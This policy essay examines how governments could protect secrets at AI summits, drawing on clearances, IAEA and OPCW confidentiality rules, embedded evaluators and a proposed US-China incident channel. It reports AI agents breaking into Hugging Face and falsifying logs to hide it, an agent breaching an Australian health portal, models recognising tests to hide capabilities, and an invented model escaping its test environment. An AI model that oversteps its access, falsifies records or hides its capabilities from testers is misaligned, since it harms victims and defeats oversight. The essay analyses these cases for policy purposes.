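Governments could settle part of the dispute by releasing old records. A delegation's instructions and internal reports would show what it considered saying, what it held back and whether it gave eavesdropping as the reason. The eavesdroppers' files would show what they learned and whether negotiators used it. For Copenhagen, the NSA's reports from the two weeks after its opening-day briefing would be far more useful than the briefing. Intelligence services usually keep such files secret for decades, so they will not help in choosing venues for the next few AI summits.

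A confidential survey after the 2027 Geneva summit could provide an answer sooner. Researchers would ask delegations whether they had withheld anything for fear of listeners, where they had met privately and whom they suspected. Comparing delegations that had their own secure rooms with the rest would be misleading, because those delegations tend to come from richer countries with more to hide. It would be better to ask the same delegations again after the 2028 summit in the Emirates. If they withheld much more there on the same subjects, the choice of host would matter for secrecy. If they withheld about as much at both summits, secure rooms and clean devices would deserve more attention than the choice of country.

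## Security clearances and confidentiality rules in international bodies

Clean phones and secure rooms help a delegation keep outsiders from listening, but once it shares a secret with another government or an international organisation, it depends on the recipients to protect it. Governments use security clearances to decide which of their own people to trust with secrets. International bodies employ people from many countries, including rival ones, so they have had to find other methods.

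### How a clearance works

A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see secrets up to a stated level. Investigators confirm the person's identity and check criminal records, debts, past jobs and foreign contacts. For the highest levels, they usually also interview the person and people who know them. Investigators look for divided loyalties and anything a foreign intelligence service could use for bribery or blackmail. Vetting can take months, and governments repeat it every few years because people's circumstances change.

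A document's classification level depends on how much damage a leak would do. Many governments use the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and someone with a Secret clearance may not read Top Secret papers.

Under the need-to-know rule, people with a security clearance may see only the secrets their work requires, even if their clearance level covers others. For example, an official with a Top Secret clearance who tests whether AI models can hack computers would not be given a colleague's report on biological weapons. This limits what the official could leak if they turned out to be a spy.

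States do not recognize each other's security clearances without an agreement. The second government has not seen the vetting file, does not know how careful the investigators were, and usually cannot punish the person for a leak. Between rivals, even better vetting would not help. If a Chinese official arrives in Geneva with the highest Chinese clearance, the Americans can infer that Beijing trusts the official, but they fear a loyal official who reports everything to Beijing.

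### Allies that accept each other's clearances

NATO members set common standards for protecting classified information in the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* on the security of information, reasoning that they could not consult and plan their defence without exchanging such information. Each member vets its own citizens, and the others accept the result. A Portuguese officer can therefore read a document that the United States has released to NATO, without American vetting, if the officer has the right clearance level and needs the document for work. Members may not pass a document to a country outside the alliance unless the government that produced it agrees.

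NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets out the detailed rules and is binding on members. It was the eighth revision, so even close allies have had to keep adjusting their standards.

When countries share classified information, poor security in one can expose what the others have shared. Herman Simm, a senior Estonian defence official, was responsible for protecting his country's classified information, including what it received from NATO, and he helped run the vetting that the other allies relied on. In 2009 an Estonian court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison for spying for Russia.

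The European Union has a similar system. National authorities vet their own citizens, and members promise to protect one another's secrets. The EU also makes agreements on classified information with countries outside it, including Switzerland in 2008 and Russia in 2010, so governments don't have to be allies to agree on how to handle secrets. But these agreements only cover what each side chooses to share.

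### How treaty inspectors protect the states they inspect

Two treaty bodies handle secrets from states that distrust each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they have given up chemical weapons. Their inspectors come from many countries and do not share a national security clearance. Both bodies instead limit what inspectors may collect, who may read it and whom they may tell.

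International bodies start by collecting as little confidential information as possible. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the chemical weapons treaty, allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Under the annex, a state that receives inspectors can point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the inspectors must work in the least intrusive way possible. The state must still show that it is complying, so it cannot avoid inspection by declaring a whole factory sensitive.

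If a state regards the design of a nuclear plant as especially sensitive, it can also ask IAEA inspectors to study the documents on the state's own premises. This gives the agency the information it needs without the documents leaving the country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to classify confidential information by criteria that it applies uniformly (text published by the Federation of American Scientists). The OPCW (1997) included a classification system in its confidentiality policy in May 1997, just after the treaty took effect. Its three levels are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected.

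OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains how to choose between them. Officials consider how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company, a person or the organisation, and how much advantage it could give someone else. The second test matters for commercial secrets because a leaked production method can save a competitor years of research, even if it causes no accident and embarrasses nobody.

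OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving a staff member access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory. The IAEA's founding statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work.

States can refuse inspectors to protect themselves from spies, but they can also use this right to remove experienced inspectors. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector in writing. It can also object later, but not to a member of a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. States have more freedom with the IAEA, because they can withdraw their acceptance of an inspector at any time. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about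 a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, conceded that the rules formally allowed this but said that Iran's decision seriously damaged the inspections.

The OPCW's Director-General investigates suspected leaks and disciplines the staff responsible. In serious cases the Director-General can also waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation itself is not liable for what its staff leak, even if a company loses a valuable formula. A separate commission hears disputes over confidentiality between a member state and the organisation. The OPCW Preparatory Commission was working on this commission's rules, and on procedures for breaches, before the treaty took effect.

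These penalties work best on people who want to keep their jobs. A government's spy in The Hague may not mind being dismissed, and a government that receives stolen information has no reason to prosecute the thief. Collecting less information limits what anyone can leak, so it is a better protection than punishing leaks.

### UN meetings without vetting

Governments choose their own delegates to United Nations meetings, and the UN does not vet them. A government can appoint a diplomat, a professor or an intelligence officer. For the General Assembly, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a letter naming the country's representatives, and a committee checks only the letters.

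UN staff have to follow the organization's confidentiality labels for its documents, but delegates answer to their governments, so they can report whatever they hear. Delegates assume that a statement to 193 delegations will become public. When members of the Security Council want to speak more freely, they hold informal consultations without journalists or an official record, though any of the 15 members can still tell others what was said.

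The advantage is that every government can take part at once. A small state doesn't need a vetting office, and other states can't keep its delegate out by calling them a security risk. The AI summits work much the same way, except that the host decides which governments to invite.

### The secrets that Soviet diplomats could not hear

These rules all concern secrets between governments, but secrecy can also divide a single delegation. Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, describes an early session of SALT, the American-Soviet missile talks. Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, got confused about which missile was larger, the huge Soviet SS-9 or the fairly small American Minuteman. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, broke protocol to correct him, then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about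 Soviet weapons because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

Graham Allison, a political scientist, was not a delegate, so his account of the request is second-hand. Ogarkov's American counterpart, General Royal Allison, does not mention the request in his interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, but he does describe how reluctant Soviet officers were to talk. When a young American captain asked one of them what the Soviets called their missiles, the officer said that they had no names. The captain then asked how the officer's friends knew which missile he meant, and the officer looked up at the sky and said that they knew.

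Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told a later meeting of former officials that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. In his telegrams to Moscow he called a Soviet bomber "Backfire", its Western name, because he had no Russian one. He once asked the foreign minister whether diplomats in the talks could visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, but this was impossible because the bombers were top secret. In another part of the discussions, also published by the Archive, a Soviet participant said that even top ambassadors did not know their country's military doctrine.

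Ogarkov's exact words are uncertain, but the Soviet military's practice of withholding information from its own diplomats is well documented. One interpretation is that the military had less to fear from telling the Americans about the SS-9, which they already knew about, than from letting Soviet diplomats learn enough to question military advice. This fits Dobrynin's complaint that the military developed the Soviet positions and did not always tell diplomats the whole story.

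The American delegation had divisions too. While it negotiated with Semenov, Kissinger was negotiating separately with Dobrynin. General Allison said the delegates knew about this channel but not what was discussed in it, and had to assume that the Soviet delegation knew what was discussed. He called the arrangement dangerous because it undercut their work. In an oral history from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, the delegation's executive secretary, Raymond Garthoff, describes how Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, tried to limit the damage. Smith usually showed the other senior delegates the private messages that Kissinger thought only Smith was reading. But Garthoff handled most of the informal talks with the Soviets himself, and some Defense Department staff resented being left out.

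An AI delegation could easily have the same problem. It might include a diplomat who leads the talks, an intelligence officer who knows what rival models can do, and an engineer who knows the weaknesses of their own company's models. If the diplomat lacks the clearance to hear what the other two know, the delegation may propose a limit that its own experts know is useless. The head of a delegation has to decide before leaving home who may hear what, because nobody can obtain a clearance during a two-day summit.

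### Do governments share more when a body can keep secrets?

International organisations usually promise openness, so a strict secrecy system needs a justification. Carnegie and Carson (2019) offer one in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, which examines why governments that know about another state's violations often keep quiet, and whether an international body can change that.

An American satellite might photograph a secret nuclear plant. Publishing the picture would reveal how good the satellite's camera is and show other states what to hide, but if the United States says nothing, the plant keeps running. The United States can avoid this choice by giving the picture to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in confidence. The agency's inspectors can then ask to visit the site, collect their own evidence and report that evidence to member states. This works only if the United States trusts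 the IAEA to protect the picture.

Carnegie and Carson tested whether governments behaved differently once the IAEA had become better at protecting what they gave it. They compiled new data on when governments disclosed intelligence and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to the summary by PoliSciData, a website on political science research, governments shared more intelligence after this change, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities worldwide fell.

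The finding on sharing is the more convincing of the two because it follows directly from the theory, but it is still hard to be sure of the cause. The IAEA improved its handling of intelligence in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme embarrassed it. The same discovery gave governments a new reason to share what they knew, whatever the agency's secrecy rules. The Cold War had also just ended, and South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons. These changes could have reduced the number of secret plants without the IAEA's help.

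The data are also incomplete, because researchers can count only disclosures that eventually became known and plants that were discovered. A very good confidentiality system would hide some of the sharing they want to measure.

*Secrets in Global Governance*, a later book by Carnegie and Carson, extends the argument to commercially sensitive economic information. A company may have proof that a foreign government is breaking a trade rule but refuse to show it because competitors would learn its costs. An AI company's position is closer to this than to the satellite example. The book's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* makes the same point as the article, that the body has to be "properly equipped". Without trained staff or secure files, an organisation's promise of discretion would probably not persuade anyone to share information.

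Sharing intelligence can also harm the organisation that receives it. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that sharing is critical to effective verification but creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. In the 1990s, for example, the UN commission searching for Iraqi weapons depended on equipment and experts from governments. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and this became much harder to dismiss in 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Later that year, the UN replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

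### Who is left out

Critics say secrecy rules favour large states. A country with many satellites and spies has much more intelligence to share, so it can influence which suspicions the inspectors pursue. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and critics point out that the agency has scrutinised Iran much more closely than Pakistan, an American partner. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so never accepted inspections of its whole programme, which weakens the comparison. The general concern is still fair, because a small state may have to vote, without seeing the evidence, on whether another country broke the rules.

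Clearance requirements can exclude small states. If a meeting admits only people with a recognised clearance, a government cannot send anyone unless it has a vetting authority and an agreement with the other governments to recognise its clearances. This would shut out many of the countries that the UN and recent summit hosts have tried to include.

Secrecy makes it harder to hold an organisation to account. In 2019 someone leaked internal documents from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that disputed its findings on a suspected chlorine attack in the Syrian town of Douma. An investigation for the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The organisation stood by its findings and said the two men did not have all the evidence. Outsiders could not easily judge this because much of the evidence was confidential. The confidentiality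 rules protected witnesses in Syria, but they also made it easy to believe that the OPCW was hiding something.

Defenders of secrecy can answer that small states gain most from a body that can receive and check secrets, because they cannot check them alone. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts soon found that the documents were forged, and its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council so in March. Most of the Council's members could not have discovered this themselves. This benefit depends on the body having its own experts, since a body without them would have passed on a false accusation.

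The best compromise is probably to keep the underlying data secret but publish the conclusions and the method, and to give every member the same basic reports, as the OPCW does. This reduces the problem, but small states still have to trust the experts.

### What a two-day summit can borrow

The AI summit series has no permanent staff, so it can hardly use rules that rely on a standing body. It could much more easily adopt rules about what people bring and say.

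| Rule | What it needs | Use at an AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising each other's clearances | A treaty and months of vetting | Only in side meetings of governments that already have one |
| Asking for the minimum | A list of what the meeting needs to know | Easy for any host |
| Common labels for documents | Criteria that everyone accepts in advance | Possible for papers in closed sessions |
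| Objecting to named people | A list that the host sends out weeks before | Reasonable for the host's staff, risky for delegates |
| Secrecy agreements and discipline | An employer that can punish a leak | Works for the host's own staff |
| A commission for disputes | A permanent organisation | Not realistic |

The right to object needs the most care. Switzerland could let delegations see the names of the interpreters and technicians who will work in closed sessions and ask for replacements. If delegations could also reject one another's members, the United States and China might remove each other's best experts, as Iran did with the IAEA's inspectors.

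Penalties for leaks can be hard to apply to foreign delegates. Swiss courts can punish a Swiss technician who leaks a document, but a foreign delegate may have immunity, so each government would have to promise to investigate leaks by its own people. A government that ordered the leak would not keep that promise. The host should therefore not encourage anyone to share information that would cause serious harm if leaked.

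A channel between two governments can more easily copy the treaty bodies. The United States and China could each name a few officials for their incident channel, agree on labels for warnings, and limit each warning to what the other side needs in order to respond. The same officials would handle later warnings, so each side could learn whether the other protects what it receives.

The hardest question for the summits is who keeps confidential papers afterwards. A permanent secretariat, which some researchers have proposed, could hold them under fixed rules. Without one, a paper that a delegation gives to the Swiss organisers in June 2027 could pass with the other files to the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host. Delegations could avoid this by showing sensitive papers in the room and taking them home again, much as the IAEA reads the most sensitive designs on the owner's premises. If the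 organisers must keep a copy, the government that wrote it should decide in advance whether the next host may see it.

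## How confidential information about AI models could be handled

Labels, secure rooms and vetted officials are useful only if negotiators have something secret to discuss, and at an AI summit they often don't. For example, ministers can agree that companies should test new models for hacking ability without knowing how any company trains its models. But a government will want evidence before it accepts a limit or believes that a rival is obeying one, and companies keep some of that evidence secret.

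### What negotiators might need to know

Reading a model's weights would not help a negotiator, because people cannot interpret the raw numbers. A government might still want to know who holds copies and how well they guard them, for example if an agreement limited who may run a certain model. Leaked weights can do permanent harm, because the developer cannot get them back and whoever has them can train the model further to remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. Some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models, so those weights do not need to be kept secret.

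Negotiators are more likely to ask about training, because governments use it to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A company can disclose that total without revealing much. Its data, training recipe and failed experiments are worth far more. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers.

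The results of dangerous-capability tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, are probably the most useful information for a negotiation. The harm from disclosing them depends on how detailed they are. An attacker learns little from a score of 30% on a set of hacking tasks, but could follow the steps in a transcript of a successful attack.

Unpatched vulnerabilities can be weak points in a model's own safeguards or flaws that a model has found in other people's software. Negotiators rarely need to know more than the number of flaws, how serious they are and the date of the fix. Users can take a long time to install a fix. The WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft published one. The attackers used a hacking tool that the American NSA had kept secret until someone leaked it. When CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's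 ChatGPT Agent in 2025, by contrast, OpenAI fixed them within one business day and told the public afterwards.

Incident records matter to governments that want to prevent a repeat. VOA reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A full record of the attack would help other companies watch for the same behaviour. But it would also reveal how the agents got in, what monitoring missed and perhaps private data from the victim's computers, so the victim has as much reason as the AI company to want it kept confidential.

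### What companies already publish

AI companies usually publish a system card with an important new model, describing how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. Many cards include scores for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI research, along with examples of strange behaviour during testing. They contain much less about training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

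Delegates can learn a good deal about what a model can do from its system card, without hearing anything confidential. But the company chooses the tests and writes the summary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders have trouble telling which reason explains a particular omission.

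### Company secrets and state secrets

A company can show its secrets to anyone who signs a contract to protect them. A government decides who may see a state secret, and it can prosecute people who reveal one. At a summit, an American official may therefore be authorized to tell the British about a classified test but need OpenAI's consent to pass on the company's training methods.

The same test can involve both kinds of secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment to see whether they revealed dangerous nuclear knowledge. Much of what the agency knows about the subject is classified, so it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was free to share. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations without seeing the classified information behind the list.

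A flaw in widely used software is harder to classify, because the software belongs to a third company and people in rival countries may depend on it. Governments can also exploit such flaws, and the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the maker about one or keep it for its own spies. Since 2021 China has required makers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the country's main civilian intelligence service gets access to these reports. An official who mentions an unpatched flaw to another government may be giving that government a way to attack computers that run the software.

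### Testing by governments

On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms. Each government would arrange external testing of models developed in its own country, working where appropriate with governments that had "aligned interests". Testing before and after release would cover risks to national security, public safety and society.

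The governments also planned to share the outcomes, but only "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately", and only with countries where the company would deploy the model. They planned to exchange staff and develop common testing methods, but made no plan to share the model, the test questions or the company's files. The agreement was not binding, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), which also quotes British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's argument that companies should not "mark their own homework".

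In August 2024 the American government institute that became CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. British and American government testers then jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

American testers have a legal duty of secrecy. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority loses their job and can go to prison for up to a year. British civil servants also have confidentiality duties. But neither country can easily punish a Brazilian or Chinese official who hears about the test results and repeats them. Most other governments have had to rely on the published reports.

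The international network of AI security institutes, which does not include China, avoided this problem by testing models that were already public. For its first joint exercise, in November 2024, it used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. The institutes could compare their methods because no company had to share confidential information. These exercises are good evidence that the institutes can work together, but not that they would trust each other with a confidential model.

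### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Testing a model just before release is too late to catch some dangers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on how closely staff watch the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work itself, but the timing of the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion.

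In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A month later Anthropic gave six people from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

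| Access | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One limited question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Wider | More internal information | Their findings, with redactions they can publicly challenge | None named |
| Employee-like | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Similar to wider access | METR |

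METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its basic design). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what the company removed. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn that something is missing and that the evaluators thought it mattered.

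OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and hoped the pilot would lead to more.

Staff also need to know what they may tell the evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Whoever is right, employees who read about the dismissals may be more careful about answering evaluators' questions.

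The evaluators have no announced duty to brief foreign governments. A minister in Nairobi or Beijing will probably learn what METR found at Anthropic by reading the same public report as everyone else.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China each announced the incident channel in a single sentence, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

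Bessent explained the American view of the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power station, for example, a quick call through the channel could stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war.

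No definition of an incident has been published, so it is unclear when a government has to send a warning. Stan reports that before the September summit the American side proposed a system for incidents that count as national security threats. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

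These thresholds would produce very different numbers of warnings. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold because the company is American, but would meet Chan's only if the damage was serious enough. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its health data portals. That breach would not meet Triolo's threshold because it happened in neither the United States nor China, although Beijing might well want to know about it.

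Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report its own deliberate attack, so the channel would mostly carry news of accidents and perhaps of criminals. She said communication about an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The two governments also need to agree on what a warning contains. One model is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to warn others when a release of radiation may cross a border and affect their safety. The state has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, the likely cause and the expected spread, and it can mark information as confidential. An AI version could require a warning whenever a system has caused or may cause serious damage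 in the other country. But radiation is easier to detect than an AI incident. Swedish instruments picked up the Chernobyl fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, whereas other countries may never discover an AI incident that a government hides.

Governments cannot pass on information that companies don't give them. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026. It gives companies 24 hours to report if lives are in immediate danger, but it normally allows 15 days, which is far too long for a warning meant to prevent a crisis.

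A hypothetical case illustrates Triolo's point about sensitive information. If the United States reported that an agent had escaped from a company's test environment, and Chinese hackers used the details to break into the same company, Washington would send vaguer warnings afterwards, or none. Even an honest recipient learns from a warning how quickly the other side noticed the problem. The channel will last only if each government can describe an incident without revealing how to cause another.

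Methods are safer to share than results, which matters for the exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects. Engineers can explain how to seal off a test environment without mentioning what any model did inside it. But they should be careful with the test questions, because a company can train its next model on them and make the test useless. The exchange may also be unequal. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and spoke of rolling out American best practices and values to the world.

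The leaders did not publicly settle these questions at their meeting in Shenzhen. When asked what minimal safeguards on AI would involve, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

### Keeping model secrets out of summits

The simplest policy is to discuss only published information at summits. Nobody then has to worry about who is listening, companies can give the engineers they send a clear rule, and small states hear the same facts as large ones. Governments reached the main agreements of the first summits without exchanging secrets about particular models.

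Critics can answer that governments would then negotiate using facts the companies had chosen to release, which again raises Sunak's concern about companies marking their own homework. If a company leaves a worrying result out of its system card, ministers may agree to a weaker rule than they would otherwise want.

Supporters can reply that a summit does not have to verify companies' claims about their models itself. It can decide that someone independent must do so, and leave the work to AI security institutes and evaluators. That works for countries with a capable institute or a company willing to admit outsiders, but all others have to trust the published report.

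### A closed track for cleared officials

Another option is a closed session at the summit for officials and experts with security clearances. They could see unpublished test results and incident records, then advise their ministers. Velasco and colleagues propose a similar track for the core group, but without the clearances. They also recommend technical and ministerial meetings between summits, which would suit this work better than a busy two-day summit in June.

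The United States and China do not accept each other's security clearances, so a summit track open only to people with clearances would either exclude China or give it American secrets. It would also exclude most small states.

A closed session for allies before the full summit would have some advantages. A smaller group can agree on more, as at Bletchley Park, and allies who share test results can arrive at the full summit with a common position. But China would suspect that the allies had already made the important decisions without it, which would make a broad agreement harder. American, British and other allied officials can also meet in a secure government building at any time of year, so they gain little by bringing their secrets to a summit, where the host controls the network.

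### Inspectors who report only conclusions

Confidential information, such as model weights and transcripts, could also stay on the company's premises. Governments would agree on a team of inspectors, who would examine the model there and report only whether it passed certain tests.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a technical version of this idea, equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. Detectors measured the radiation, a computer inside a shielded box compared the readings with agreed limits, and the inspectors saw only a green or a red light. The project ended in 2002 without any real inspections.

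For an AI model, the governments would first agree on the tests. The company would run them on its own computers while the inspectors watched, and the report would give the model's name, the tests and the results as pass or fail. Unlike plutonium, a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Apollo Research calls this evaluation awareness and considers it another reason for deeper access. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the company was showing them the model it actually used, which gives them a further reason to see more than pass-or-fail results.

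The size of the inspection team is also a concern. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. An international team could be bigger, but each additional inspector would increase the risk of a leak.

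Choosing inspectors would be even harder. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, also runs a joint business group with the company, although a group of evaluators had argued against such ties. Washington would hardly let inspectors chosen by Beijing into an American AI company, and Beijing would refuse inspectors chosen by Washington. Both might accept inspectors from third countries, much as they accept IAEA inspectors, but the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, which makes even this unlikely for now.

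Companies could start on a smaller scale by letting evaluators answer a short list of questions that several governments had agreed on. The closest existing arrangement is METR's work at Anthropic, which provides more than a pass or fail result because METR publishes its reasoning.

### An invented example

The company and events in this example are fictional. In May 2027 an American company called Norland tests a new model before release. The model tries to break into a copy of a hospital network and succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts, using a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software. Hospitals in 60 countries use the software. Its maker needs until 5 July, two weeks after the Geneva summit opens, to finish a fix. In one run the model also escapes from the test environment and spends eleven minutes on a real server at a hospital in Shanghai before staff stop it.

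Norland's engineers and embedded evaluators can see the transcripts. The company immediately reports the flaw to the software's maker, CAISI and the American cybersecurity agency. The US government may then help important users protect themselves, as the Treasury did in 2026 when it worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities that new models might exploit. Foreign hospitals would probably learn about the flaw later.

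The eleven-minute intrusion in Shanghai is an incident, at least by Triolo's threshold. The test result alone would not be, because the model broke into a copy. Over the incident channel, the United States would give the server's address, the times of the intrusion and what the model did there, and would state that the intrusion was an accident and had ended.

The hospital would then want to know how the model got in. If Washington explains, Chinese intelligence could learn of a flaw that stays open in American hospitals until July. If it refuses, patients in Shanghai remain at risk from anyone else who finds the same flaw. As a compromise, Washington could advise the hospital to switch off remote access until the fix arrives. This would strongly hint at where the flaw is, but would reveal much less than a description of it.

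In a closed session in Geneva, American officials could tell other governments with testing institutes how they had built the test and how often the model succeeded. They should include the number of attempts, because a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If the model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts, the observed rate would be 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The officials would leave out the name of the software in case the host or another delegation was listening.

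In plenary, the American minister would say only that testers had found a serious hacking capability in an unreleased model and that the company had postponed its release. That is enough to support a proposal that every country require such tests.

| Information | Plenary | Closed session | Incident channel | At the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model found an unknown flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
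| Success rate and test design | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Details of the Shanghai intrusion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the software and the flaw | No | No | Protective advice until the fix | Yes |
| Transcripts of the attacks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weights and training methods | No | No | No | Only those whose work requires them |

After 5 July, Norland could publish the flaw and the success rate in its system card, but it should wait to describe the attack in detail until most hospitals have installed the fix.

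In this example, the closed session adds only the success rate and the test design, which the institutes could have exchanged without a summit. The session would be more valuable if the flaw were in old medical devices that nobody could repair. Governments would then have to decide together which devices to disconnect, and they could not do that without knowing which were vulnerable.

### What would settle the choice

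Researchers could test how much negotiators need confidential information about a model by asking two groups of experienced officials to negotiate the same rule. One group would see only the model's system card, and the other would also see the unpublished results. If the two groups reached similar agreements, governments would have little reason to bring model secrets to summits. The researchers could use an older model, whose secrets have lost most of their value.

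METR's published assessments will help governments judge the inspectors. The most useful facts would be how many redactions Anthropic required, how many METR challenged, and whether a later incident involved something Anthropic had removed. If METR rarely objects and identifies problems in its reports before they cause harm, governments could reasonably rely on its conclusions without seeing the files. A record of missed incidents would strengthen the case for giving officials direct access to the files.

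The United States and China could test the incident channel with a drill based on a fictional accident like Norland's. Each side would record how long its warning took, what it left out and whether the recipient could act on the rest. They could repeat the drill with a different accident a few months later and compare the results. The drills would cost little and would not require either government to reveal a real secret.
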